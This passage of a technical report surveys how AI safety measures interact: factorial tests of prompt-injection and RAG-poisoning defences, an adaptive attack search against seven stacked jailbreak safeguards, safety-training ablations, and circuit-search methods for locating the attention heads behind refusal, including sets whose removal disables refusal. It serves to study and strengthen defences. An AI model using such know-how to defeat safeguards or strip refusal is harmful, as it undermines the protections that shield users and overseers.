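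The selection also has no run with exactly four changes, so it contains none of the usual leave-one-out tests of the full recipe. We can't tell from the gate's average of roughly zero whether removing the gate from the five-change model would help.

Repeating the runs was important. With one seed, the standard method estimates noise from the spread of the effects themselves, which gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 per run. The repeats gave 0.0036. Under the first estimate, the normalisation and all the interactions would have looked like noise.

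These results are all about prediction loss in small models. Safety scores are often all-or-nothing, and scoring that way can itself create interactions, so we can't assume that safety measures combine as well as these changes did.

### Safeguards in every combination

A few studies have tested every combination of their safeguards and measured a security outcome. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) built three layers of defense against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. Layer 1 screens the user's input, layer 2 stops retrieved documents from overriding the operator's instructions, and layer 3 checks the output. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three models. The last column gives the rate we would expect if each layer's proportional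 reduction in successful attacks did not depend on which other layers were on.

| Layers on | Attacks that succeeded | Expected from single layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | |
| 1 | 44.2% | |
| 2 | 51.8% | |
| 3 | 38.6% | |
| 1 and 2 | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 26.7% | 23.9% |
| 2 and 3 | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% |

The abstract wrongly claims that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual contributions. The separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points, while the joint reduction is 60.1. No defence could have reached 79.6, since there were only 71.4 points to remove. But the layers combine better than independent ones would, mainly because layers 2 and 3 work well together.

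Testing the layers one at a time would have given two different estimates of their total contribution. The effects of adding each layer alone to the undefended chatbot add up to 79.6 points, while the effects of removing each one from the full system add up to only 46.7. No layer looks useless in either test.

The false alarms are harder to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues report that layers 2 and 3 together wrongly blocked 7.4% of harmless queries, and that adding layer 1 lowered this to 4.8%. They attribute the drop to layer 2 keeping injections away from layer 3, but both systems include layer 2, so it can't explain the difference. The test had 224 harmless queries, so the difference is about six queries.

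In the other complete test, the choice of score changes the conclusion entirely. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tests defences against false documents planted in a system that answers questions about British building rules. One defence discards documents that aren't on an approved list. Another withholds any answer that a checking model can't confirm from the cited evidence. A third checks the system's automatically built graph of facts against values taken from the official documents. This third defence had no measurable effect on accuracy and is switched off in the table, which covers 72 poisoned questions, each asked three times.

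| Defences on | Attack succeeded | Refused to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Document filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Answer checker | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% |

The two defences look like partial backups for each other when measured by attack success. Removing the checker raises attack success to 2.3%, removing the filter raises it to 4.6%, and removing both raises it to 15.7%. But the checker sharply reduces correct answers because it refuses most questions, including many that the filter had already made safe to answer. The filter adds 43.5 points of accuracy on its own but only 14.8 when the checker is on. He concludes that a zero attack rate is not evidence of detection unless it is reported with the refusal rate.

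### Seven safeguards and an adaptive attacker

The two-filter formula assumes that both filters receive the same requests, but a real attacker can rewrite a request until it gets past whichever filters are in place. In an August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much difference this makes.

They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model that they chose because attacks on it often succeed. One was a separate guard model that classifies requests and replies. The others were a filter for improbable text, a test for odd tokens, two probes that read the model's activations (one in an early layer and one in a middle layer), a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a vote over scrambled copies of the request. An automated search rewrote 100 harmful requests to defeat each safeguard separately and then several together. They repeated each search three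 times.

The predicted column below gives the share of requests that got past every safeguard in the stack when the attacker faced each one separately.

| Safeguards | Best single safeguard | Predicted for the stack | Measured for the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter and odd-token test | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
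| Odd-token test and scrambled vote | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All except the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the four pairs did better than its best member. If failures in the first pair had been independent, 53% of requests would have got through. The separately measured failures predicted 65%, but the attacker got 72% through. Stacking six safeguards helped, but less than half as much as the single results predicted. We can learn little about the other six from the full stack, because the guard model alone stopped nearly everything.

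Part of the reason is that several safeguards did almost nothing at these settings. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same 800 attack prompts through each of the seven safeguards, and four of them nearly always returned the response the model gave without any safeguard.

Failures of the six weaker safeguards had an average correlation of 0.585, mostly because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Two independent runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.620, so correlated failures don't prove that two safeguards share blind spots or are redundant.

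The stack also refused more harmless requests than separate tests of its safeguards had indicated. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its reply, so the stack can behave in ways that no single safeguard does, and testing them separately could not have revealed these refusals.

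A safeguard's apparent importance also depended on the attack. The guard model let through 3% of requests under the main search, but 19% when another language model rewrote them, even though the rewriting attack made about a thirtieth as many attempts. An ablation study using only the main search would have made the guard look nearly sufficient.

### Ingredients of safety training

Studies of safety training usually rely on leave-one-out, as in *SAVeR²* (2026), or add-one-in, as in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026). With add-one-in, the credit each part receives can depend on the order in which parts are added.

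Some studies of two-stage training report results for each stage alone and for both together. In *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025), a model that reads images and text gave safe replies to 43.9% of attacks before training, 90.2% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 81.6% after reinforcement learning alone. After both stages, nearly all its replies were safe. The paper calls both stages indispensable, which is hard to reconcile with the 90.2% from supervised fine-tuning alone. If each stage cut unsafe replies by the same proportion with or without the other, about 3% of replies would still be unsafe after both, so the combined result is roughly what two independent measures would give.

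*Pragma-VL* (2026) reports safety scores of 48.8% and 59.9% for its two stages alone and 63.5% for both, and attributes the higher combined score to synergy. If synergy means that the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, the starting model would have to score above 45.2%. A version with standard fine-tuning scored 40.1%, so synergy in that sense is doubtful.

An ingredient can also look harmful when it is tested before the others are added. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) added data measures step by step and found that training only on the safest data made attacks more successful than training on everything, probably because the model had never seen unsafe patterns. Adding rephrased unsafe text and examples of refusal then improved safety. A developer using forward selection would have stopped at the first step. A follow-up, *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*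 (2025), tested the recipes against an attack that removes refusal from the model's activations. The full recipe, which starts from the same filtered data, resisted the attack best. Neither result shows whether the filtering still helps once the other measures are in place, because that would require testing the full recipe without it.

Two measures can also be needed against different attacks. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with combinations of two safeguards. One filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. The other, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations on a dangerous topic. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, but could still use dangerous information supplied in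 the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this second attack. Testing only one of these attacks could therefore make one of the safeguards look unnecessary. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with dangerous information in the prompt.

### Lowering one risk and raising another

Each measure so far has had one job, and an ablation study that scores only that job will miss any effect on other risks. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) studied 32 models, each with a defence for safety, fairness or privacy. They compared each model with its undefended version on risks that the defence did not target.

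The other risk changed by a statistically significant amount in 128 of 166 comparisons (77.1%), rising in 83 and falling in 45. In the 18 models that the researchers trained themselves, it rose in 42 comparisons and fell in 37. In 14 models released by other groups, it rose in 41 and fell in 8. Fairness defences were especially likely to make privacy worse.

Ordinary further training can also change a model's risks, so for four of the cases Meng and colleagues trained the undefended model on harmless mathematics problems for the same number of steps as the defence. In one case, a privacy defence had raised compliance with harmful requests by 35.2%, while the mathematics training lowered it by 5.8%. In two of the four cases, the mathematics training also raised the risk that the defence had raised, but by less. These controls make it likely that the defences had real side effects in the four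 cases, but the researchers had picked those cases because the risk increased. The significance tests used five random seeds for generating replies, so they don't show how much the results would vary if someone trained the same defence again.

*Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, applied defences one after another, testing 144 ordered pairs using six defences on six models. In 57 of them, the second defence reduced its own target risk but undid some of the first one's protection. Most consistently, a form of adversarial safety training applied after either of two fairness defences reversed between 19% and 72% of the earlier reduction in bias in all six models. Other pairs helped in one model and hurt in another. The researchers trained each pair only once, so they treat the 57 as a description of those runs and not as an estimate of how often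 conflicts occur.

A conflict of this kind can occur without an interaction. Suppose safety training raises a bias score by 5 points whether or not the model has had fairness training. The two effects then add, and testing each defence alone on both risks would predict the result. The defences interact only if the increase is different in a model that has already had fairness training. The count of conflicts doesn't separate these cases.

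*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change: editing facts, unlearning dangerous knowledge, and compressing the model to save computation. Most of the work used Llama-3 8B, and it is now mostly of historical interest because the methods and models have moved on. Compression often weakened edits and unlearning, and the order of the changes mattered a great deal. For example, edits made by fine-tuning survived much better if the researchers pruned the model before editing it. Scores on a general knowledge test were a poor guide to whether the changes had survived each other. An on-or-off factorial design would miss the effect of order because it treats "edited and compressed" as a single condition.

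### How often developers test combinations

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) gives the best count of published practice, covering 19 layered defences against prompt injection. Sixteen of the studies measured the parts' contributions by removing or isolating them, and only one, by Ahmed and colleagues, tested every subset. Four others tested parts alone and together, which is also a complete test if there are only two parts. The sample came from keyword searches, so it is a rough guide even to this field.

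Complete tests of safety training seem to be rarer still, and no leading commercial laboratory appears to have published one. Factorial experiments elsewhere do measure safety outcomes, but they often vary something other than the safeguards. For instance, *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) tests all eight combinations of three features of a patient's question. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) states that measuring interactions between defences would need a full factorial design. Its stated reason for not using one is to get a cleaner estimate of each defence's separate contribution.

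Even when every combination is tested, the results depend on what "off" means. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş studied a security gateway that sends borderline inputs to a final classifier. With the classifier off, the system still has to allow or block those inputs. Depending on that choice, switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş instead left the classifier in place and fixed its verdict, they found that it could affect at most 152 decisions. Choosing between zero and mean ablation for an attention head raises a similar problem.

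Noise also limits which effects these tests can detect. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) tested three defences on six AI agents, and only five of the 18 effects were clearly larger than the changes that a new random seed could cause. One defence, which repeats the original instruction after the untrusted text, lowered attack success on Qwen3-32B by 18.5 and 16.0 points in two runs. Neither reduction was clearly larger than seed noise, because changing the seed alone altered about 10% of the agent's verdicts and the threshold was 21.0 points. An interaction is harder to detect than a single effect because it combines the noise from four scores instead of two.

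## Stepwise pruning and penalised search over components

Testing every combination is feasible for a few safeguards, but not for the roughly 32,000 connections between the components of GPT-2 small. Researchers who want the whole circuit behind a behaviour therefore automate the search. Some search methods remove one connection at a time and compare the damage with a threshold, much like stepwise selection. Others fit all the connections at once and add a penalty for each one they keep.

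### Pruning one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the best-known stepwise method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It cuts connections rather than whole components. Cutting the connection from head A to head B means that B receives A's output from an altered prompt, while every other component still receives A's normal output. The program

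1. starts with the full network and lists its components from the output back to the input;
2. takes the connections into each component one at a time, those from later layers first;
3. cuts the connection and measures how far the network's predictions now are from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence;
4. leaves the connection cut for good if the divergence has risen by less than a fixed threshold τ, and otherwise restores it;
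5. moves on to the next connection and never returns to an earlier one.

ACDC is close to backward elimination, except that it follows a fixed order instead of dropping the least useful term first, and it doesn't refit the remaining weights.

Stepwise pruning improves on a table of single ablations because each test starts from the network as pruned so far. A toy network from Chen and colleagues shows how much this helps with an OR pair. Heads A and B each output 1, and a later unit receives their sum x and outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

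- With both heads, x is 2 and the output is 1.
- Without A, x is 1 and the output is still 1, so ACDC removes A for good.
- Without B as well, x is 0 and the output falls to 0, so ACDC keeps B.

Ablating one head at a time would have found neither head. ACDC finds one, and if it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Conmy and colleagues treat the testing order as a setting to be chosen and report one case where it affected their results.

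When heads are imperfect backups for each other, the threshold also affects which ones are kept. In the pair that opened this report, removing either head lowers the refusal score by 0.05, and removing both lowers it by 0.90. With a threshold of 0.10, the same rule drops head A but keeps head B, because removing B as well would lower the score by another 0.85. A threshold of 0.04 would keep both, but it would also keep every other head whose removal lowers the score by 0.04 or more.

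Pruning with a fixed threshold can even remove a whole mechanism. In the model whose refusals depend on thirty heads, each head adds 0.1 to the lead of refusing over complying. If the program accepts any removal that lowers this lead by less than 0.15, it removes all thirty heads and the model stops refusing.

ACDC still did well on some known circuits. On the task of choosing a later year, it kept 68 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand, and these covered all five types of component in the circuit. But it tended to miss heads that work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues scored name completion by logit difference, ACDC didn't recover the negative name movers. When they used the divergence instead, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds.

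### A gate on every connection

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, search for all the connections together. They give the connection from component j to component i a gate z between 0 and 1, so that component i receives

Σ [z × (j's normal output) + (1 − z) × (j's output on the altered prompt)]

added up over all the earlier components j. An open gate (z = 1) leaves the connection intact, and a closed one (z = 0) cuts it in the same way as ACDC. The model's own weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the gates. It minimises

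D(full model ‖ gated model) + charge for open gates

where D is the divergence between the two sets of predictions. The LASSO charges for the size of each coefficient, but here the charge depends on how many gates are open.

Gradient descent can't reduce a simple count of open gates, because the count stays the same when a gate moves slightly and then jumps when it closes. Bhaskar and colleagues avoid this problem by making the gates random during training. For each gate, the program draws a number s between 0 and 1, computes 1.2s − 0.1, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. A draw below about 0.08 closes the gate completely, and one above about 0.92 opens it completely. A trainable parameter shifts the draws up or down. The chance that a gate is open then changes smoothly with the parameter, so gradient descent can reduce the expected number of open gates.

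Bhaskar and colleagues set a target for the share of connections to cut and raise it gradually, while the program adjusts the penalty to match. They also give each component its own gate, because the search had trouble reaching small circuits when it could only close connections one by one. At the end, the program rounds every gate to 0 or 1.

Gates don't solve the redundancy problem. In the toy OR pair, the output with partly open gates is the smaller of 1 and z_A + z_B. If the loss is 1 minus the output, one fully open gate brings it to zero, and opening the second only increases the penalty. The search therefore keeps one head, and which one it keeps depends on the gates' starting values.

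The search can fail in a different way on an AND pair. Suppose the pair's output is max(0, z_A + z_B − 1), and each gate adds a penalty of 0.2 when fully open. Keeping both heads gives a total loss of 0.4 and dropping both gives 1, so the search should keep them. But if the gates start at 0.4 each, the output is zero and a small change in either gate leaves it at zero, so only the penalty has any effect, and it closes both gates. Random gates reduce this risk, since some draws will open both at once.

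### Comparisons between the searches

The first comparison favoured stepwise pruning. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older penalised method, subnetwork probing, which puts gates on components instead of connections. ACDC was better at recovering the known circuits for name completion, choosing a later year and one of two compiled programs. But they scored the methods by connections, which suits ACDC. On a control network with reset weights, where there should be no circuit to find, the penalised method was somewhat more likely than ACDC to find one.

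Edge Pruning did much better. The table compares it with ACDC and with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection alone and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The task is name completion with 30 sentence templates, and each method cut about 96.6% of the connections.

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 400 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
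|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | not run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.66 | 43 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.22 | 49 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so ACDC's circuits did worse than chance here. At equal quality, Edge Pruning needed less than half as many connections as ACDC. ACDC was about as good as Edge Pruning on two easier tasks, name completion with a single template and choosing between "he" and "she", unless the circuits had to be very small. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing connections one at a time is a good enough approximation for simple tasks, but refusal is probably not that simple.

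These scores measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, which is what Edge Pruning trains for. Bhaskar and colleagues also checked how well each method recovered the components that people had found by hand. Edge Pruning did slightly better than ACDC on name completion and slightly worse on choosing a later year. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that people had found those components by ablating them one at a time, without considering interactions. The penalised search is clearly better at producing small, accurate circuits, but not clearly better at finding known components.

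Li and Janson, who introduced optimal ablation, proposed another penalised search, uniform gradient sampling. It estimates the probability θ that each connection belongs to the circuit. During training, each connection's gate is usually fully open or fully closed, but with probability θ(1 − θ) it takes a random value in between, and the search uses the gradients at those values to update θ. This happens a quarter of the time at θ = 0.5 but only about 1% of the time at θ = 0.99, so the search focuses on the connections whose membership is least certain. It also tests each connection alongside many different combinations of the others.

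On name completion, this search found a circuit with 385 connections and a divergence of 0.22. The circuit had 52% fewer connections than the smallest ACDC circuit of similar quality. The search also beat EAP and a search that used random gates like those in Edge Pruning, on two tasks and with several ways of replacing the cut connections. The random-gate search was penalised too, so some of the improvement must come from the training technique rather than the penalty.

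Results also depend on the value that replaces an ablated component. A search that trains by gradient descent can learn the constants for optimal ablation along with the gates. This is impractical for ACDC because the best constants change with every candidate circuit. With 1,000 connections kept, optimal ablation gave a divergence 32% lower than replacement from altered prompts and 88% lower than resample ablation. It also greatly narrowed the gap between the hand-found name-completion circuit and those found by search. Under the older replacements, searches found circuits with fewer connections and a divergence 84% to 85% lower than the hand-found circuit's, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size was only 29% lower.

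*Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) removed the randomness from the gates. In its method, continuous sparsification, each gate is σ(βs), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, s is the trainable parameter, and β rises during training. As β rises, the gates become nearly open or nearly closed. For example, a gate with s = 0.5 moves from 0.62 at β = 1 to 0.99 at β = 10, while one with s = −0.5 moves from 0.38 to 0.01. The penalty is λ times the sum of the gates.

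They applied it to individual activations in a small model trained to edit strings of symbols. The circuits for ten editing operations kept between 13% and 39% of the activations and closely matched the full model's predictions. The method also recovered every neuron in four compiled programs, although such programs often have no interactions for a search to miss. The main results don't compare the method with ACDC or patching scores, so they can't show whether it finds more than a stepwise search would.

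In one of their results, two circuits performed well on a task only when combined. The task, "echo", is to copy a string and then add its last symbol again. The circuit for repeating a string had 6% accuracy, the circuit for reversing a string had 0%, and the two together had 78%.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also favours learned gates over gradient scores. In models trained to have mostly zero weights, learned gates found much smaller circuits at every level of accuracy. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that their results depend on settings such as the size of the penalty, the learning rate and the starting values, rather than on order as in ACDC. None of these methods has displaced the others, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses ACDC, Edge Pruning and a refined version of EAP.

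### Keeping a behaviour and destroying it

ACDC and the penalised searches above all look for a small set of connections that can reproduce the behaviour when everything else is cut. Someone could instead look for a small set whose removal destroys the behaviour. In both cases the search could charge λ for each member of the set S:

- to find a sufficient set, minimise D(full model ‖ only S) + λ × (size of S);
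- to find a set whose removal destroys the behaviour, maximise D(full model ‖ everything except S) − λ × (size of S).

Suppose a model's refusal score is the sum of two parts. The first adds 1 if heads A and B are both present, and the second adds 1 if at least one of heads C and D is present. The intact model scores 2.

| Set | Score with only this set | Score without this set |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 0 |
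| A, B, C | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, D | 1 | 0 |
| A, C | 1 | 1 |

The smallest sufficient set is A, B and C (or A, B and D). It contains both members of the AND pair but only one of the OR pair, because adding the other would increase the penalty without improving the score. The smallest set whose removal destroys the refusal is A, C and D (or B, C and D). It must include both C and D, since either one alone would preserve the OR pair's contribution to the score, but removing either A or B is enough to disable the AND pair.

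A lower penalty wouldn't help the first search find D. With C already in the set, D improves nothing, so any penalty above zero excludes it. The objective therefore matters as much as the penalty. A tester could start with a sufficient set to explain how the model refuses. But that set would mislead a tester who wants to know what an attacker would have to disable, because the model could still refuse after the attacker removed every head in it. That tester needs the second kind of set.

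Repeated runs of Edge Pruning hint at this kind of redundancy in a real model. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the search on GPT-2 small for three tasks, using 12 random starting points for each. The circuits were almost equally good, but the overlap between two of them (the connections they shared, divided by all the connections in either) was usually between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, two circuits of equal size share three quarters of their connections. Some of the connections they don't share may be interchangeable, as Bhaskar and colleagues suggest, although training noise could also change which borderline connections survive.

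Bhaskar and colleagues found another possible sign when they cut connections one at a time in both the full model and the circuit. Cutting some connections made no difference to the full model but a small difference to the circuit. The surviving member of an OR pair would behave like this, because the search has already removed its backup. They mention missing backups as one explanation and advise checking any conclusion about a circuit on the full model.

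### Separating AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues propose to find both members of each pair by searching twice. The first search removes connections from the normal run, as ACDC does. The second starts from the run on the altered prompt and restores connections one at a time. If restoring a connection changes a lot, the search cuts it again and counts it as part of the circuit; otherwise the connection stays restored. The connections that remain cut at the end are enough to destroy the behaviour, so the second search is a stepwise version of the second objective.

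The table gives their analysis of which members of a pair each method can find.

| Method | OR pair, by removal | AND pair, by removal | OR pair, by restoration | AND pair, by restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores (EAP) | Neither | Both | Both | Neither |
| Stepwise pruning (ACDC) | One | Both | Both | One |
| Learned gates (Edge Pruning) | One | Both | Both | One |

Gradient scores do worst because, like single ablation, they estimate each connection's effect with all the others unchanged. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) also warns that edge attribution patching (EAP) can miss critical interactions.

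Combining the two searches roughly doubles the computation. For ACDC, Chen and colleagues sum the changes from removing and restoring a connection, then compare the total with the threshold. For EAP, they add the two gradient scores. For Edge Pruning, they train two sets of gates separately and average them, because training on both objectives at once made the gradients interfere with each other.

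Chen and colleagues then label a connection AND if only the removal search found it, OR if only the restoration search did, and ADDER if both did. According to their own analysis, when the searches use ACDC or Edge Pruning, removal finds one member of each OR pair and restoration finds both, so the rule labels one member OR and the other ADDER. The labels also depend on the two circuits being the same size. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, the rule will label some that contribute separately as AND or OR.

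The share of each type varied with the method. In GPT-2 small, ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP found far fewer OR connections, and Edge Pruning found few of either AND or OR, so most of its connections were ADDER. Chen and colleagues attribute this to ACDC keeping every connection above its threshold, while the other two methods favour connections with large individual effects. The shares therefore don't show how common redundancy is in the model.

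Chen and colleagues compared combined and ordinary circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on three tasks. The combined circuits were more complete, in that removing them hurt performance noticeably more than removing the ordinary ones. The difference was largest for EAP. We'd expect this if the second search had found missing backups, but any other important connections it added would have the same effect. The combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as the ordinary ones, which Chen and colleagues concede makes it hard to demonstrate a practical advantage.

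They also generated 30 circuits from different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair disagreed. The table shows how much the combined search reduced the average disagreement on name completion.

| Connections in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Each replaced connection counts twice, once for the circuit that lost it and once for the circuit that gained it. A reduction of 89.6 therefore means that two Edge Pruning circuits of 1,000 connections shared about 45 more connections. If the ordinary circuits overlapped as much as those of Bhaskar and colleagues, each would have had about 250 connections that the other lacked. The combined search would then have removed less than a fifth of the variation between runs.

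The name-completion circuit makes sense under this sorting. OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. The three name movers came out as an ADDER, which agrees with the joint ablations by Gong and colleagues, where the effects of ablating these heads were close to additive.

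Two searches can still miss a component when the gates are nested. In the earlier example, the model refuses when head C is active along with A or B. The smallest sufficient set is C with either A or B, and the smallest set whose removal destroys the refusal is C alone. If the first search returns C and A, neither search finds B. A stepwise restoration search would find both A and B if it happened to test C first, but not otherwise. Chen and colleagues assume in their proofs that every gate feeds directly into the output, which rules out this case. Repeating the search in different orders would help but would take more runs.

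### Circuits that different tasks share

Even a complete circuit may contain little that is specific to the behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, name completion and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers chose components by gradient-based scores instead of a penalised search. A task's circuit consisted of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of its examples.

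When the units were whole heads and feed-forward layers, circuits for different tasks shared most of their components. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second scoring method, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward layers. The researchers think those layers do general work that every task depends on.

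Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons did. But the neurons chosen varied so much between examples that a task's circuit typically covered only about 4% of those chosen for any one example. For whole components, the figure was 78% to 89%, depending on the scoring method.

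The choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. By the overlap measure used for the Edge Pruning circuits, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the main method's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

This could easily mislead a safety tester. If removing a "refusal circuit" of heads and layers stops a model from refusing, the circuit may contain components that the model uses for every task. The tester should therefore also remove circuits of similar size found for unrelated tasks and see whether refusals drop just as much. A search could build in this check by penalising damage to other tasks as well as the number of components. The researchers similarly ask whether a gradient scoring method could take specificity into account.

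### Penalised search on safety behaviour

A brief literature search found no study that used a penalised search to find the components behind refusal or any other safety behaviour, and therefore none that compared such a search with single ablation. Studies of refusal, including the one by Chu and colleagues, mostly rank components by a score. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) ranks neurons by a gradient estimate of how much removing each one would impair refusal. It then retrains the model with the top neurons switched off, so that refusal has to rely on other neurons. *BLOCK-EM* applied its penalty only to features that the researchers had already selected one at a time.

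Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million connections. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours. That is not much more than the 850 GPU-hours Zhou and colleagues estimated for ablating every head in Llama-2-7b-chat one at a time. A search with gates only on the heads should take much less computation than one with gates on millions of connections.

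The score is a harder problem, because gates need a score that changes smoothly, and a judge's verdict on a finished reply does not. The search would have to use a substitute, such as how much more likely refusal is than compliance at the first token. That substitute can fall sharply without making the model comply, as it did when Liu and colleagues removed 50 neurons from Qwen3-4B.

A fair comparison would therefore use the substitute only to choose the heads. For example, the researchers could choose three sets of 20 heads: those with the largest single-ablation effects, those from a penalised search for a sufficient set, and those from a penalised search for a set whose removal destroys refusal. They would then remove each set from the same model, generate full replies to new harmful requests, and check how much each removal damages ordinary tasks.

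## Factorial and random-subset designs over components

Pruning and penalised searches each produce a single set of components. A tester can instead remove many components at random, record the score, repeat this thousands of times, and fit a model that predicts the score from the components that remained. This way, the tester doesn't have to guess in advance which components belong together.

### What random subsets reveal

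Let xᵢ be 1 if component i stays in a run and 0 if the tester removes it, and let each component stay with probability p. The simplest model is additive:

score ≈ b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here b₁ estimates the main effect of component 1, its average effect across the runs. Adding products such as x₁x₂ lets one component's effect depend on another. As in a factorial design, every run helps estimate every effect. With 1,000 runs at p = 0.5, about 500 keep head A and 500 remove it, and each of the four possible states of heads A and B occurs about 250 times.

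Redundant components show up in these averages because many runs have already removed their substitutes. Suppose any one of m interchangeable components is enough to make a model refuse. Adding one of them changes the result only if the other m − 1 are all absent, so its average effect is

(1 − p)^(m − 1)

If the model needs all m components, the average effect is p^(m − 1) instead. The table gives the average effect of one component for several small circuits that score 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't.

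| The behaviour needs | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Any one of eight | about 0 | about 0 | 0.008 | 0.13 |
| Both of two | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All of eight | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.008 | about 0 |
| C, and either A or B (effect of A) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Exactly one of two | −0.98 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ablating one component at a time corresponds closely to the p = 0.99 column, where a redundant pair is almost undetectable. At p = 0.5, the members of an OR pair and an AND pair are equally detectable. Heads A and B in the nested circuit also become detectable, although removing or restoring one component at a time could not find them.

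Large redundant groups are still hard to find. At p = 0.5, only one run in 256 removes all eight components in an interchangeable group. If the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average effect estimated from 5,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.008, which is as large as the effect itself.

The last row of the table is an exclusive-or pair, where the model refuses if exactly one of the two components is present. Adding A turns refusal on when B is absent and off when B is present, so A's average effect is zero at p = 0.5. An additive fit would miss the pair, but a fit with the product term would find it. Single ablation would also find it, since removing either component from the intact model turns refusal on.

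### The cost of heavy ablation

Setting p near 0.5 is good for exposing redundancy but may leave too little of the network intact for the behaviour to occur. If nearly every run scores zero, every average effect also shrinks towards zero.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* shows how severe this can be. Ablating random sets of 30 heads barely affected copying in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia-2.8B the community of heads that supports copying contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Ablating a control set of the same size, which included 222 heads from the community, destroyed 90.5% of the copying ability. A random subset at p = 0.5 would also remove about half of the community. In GPT-Neo, ablating random control sets destroyed 97.1% of the ability when the sets had as many heads in each layer as the community, and 63.5% when they matched only its total size.

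Removing fewer heads at a time reduces this problem but makes it rare for any given pair to be removed together. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) used 256 random masks that each switched off 32 heads, then 1,024 masks that each switched off only 8, to limit the confusion from broad damage. In a network with 144 heads, the 32-head masks would remove both members of a given pair in about 12 of 256 runs, and the 8-head masks would do so in about 3 of 1,024.

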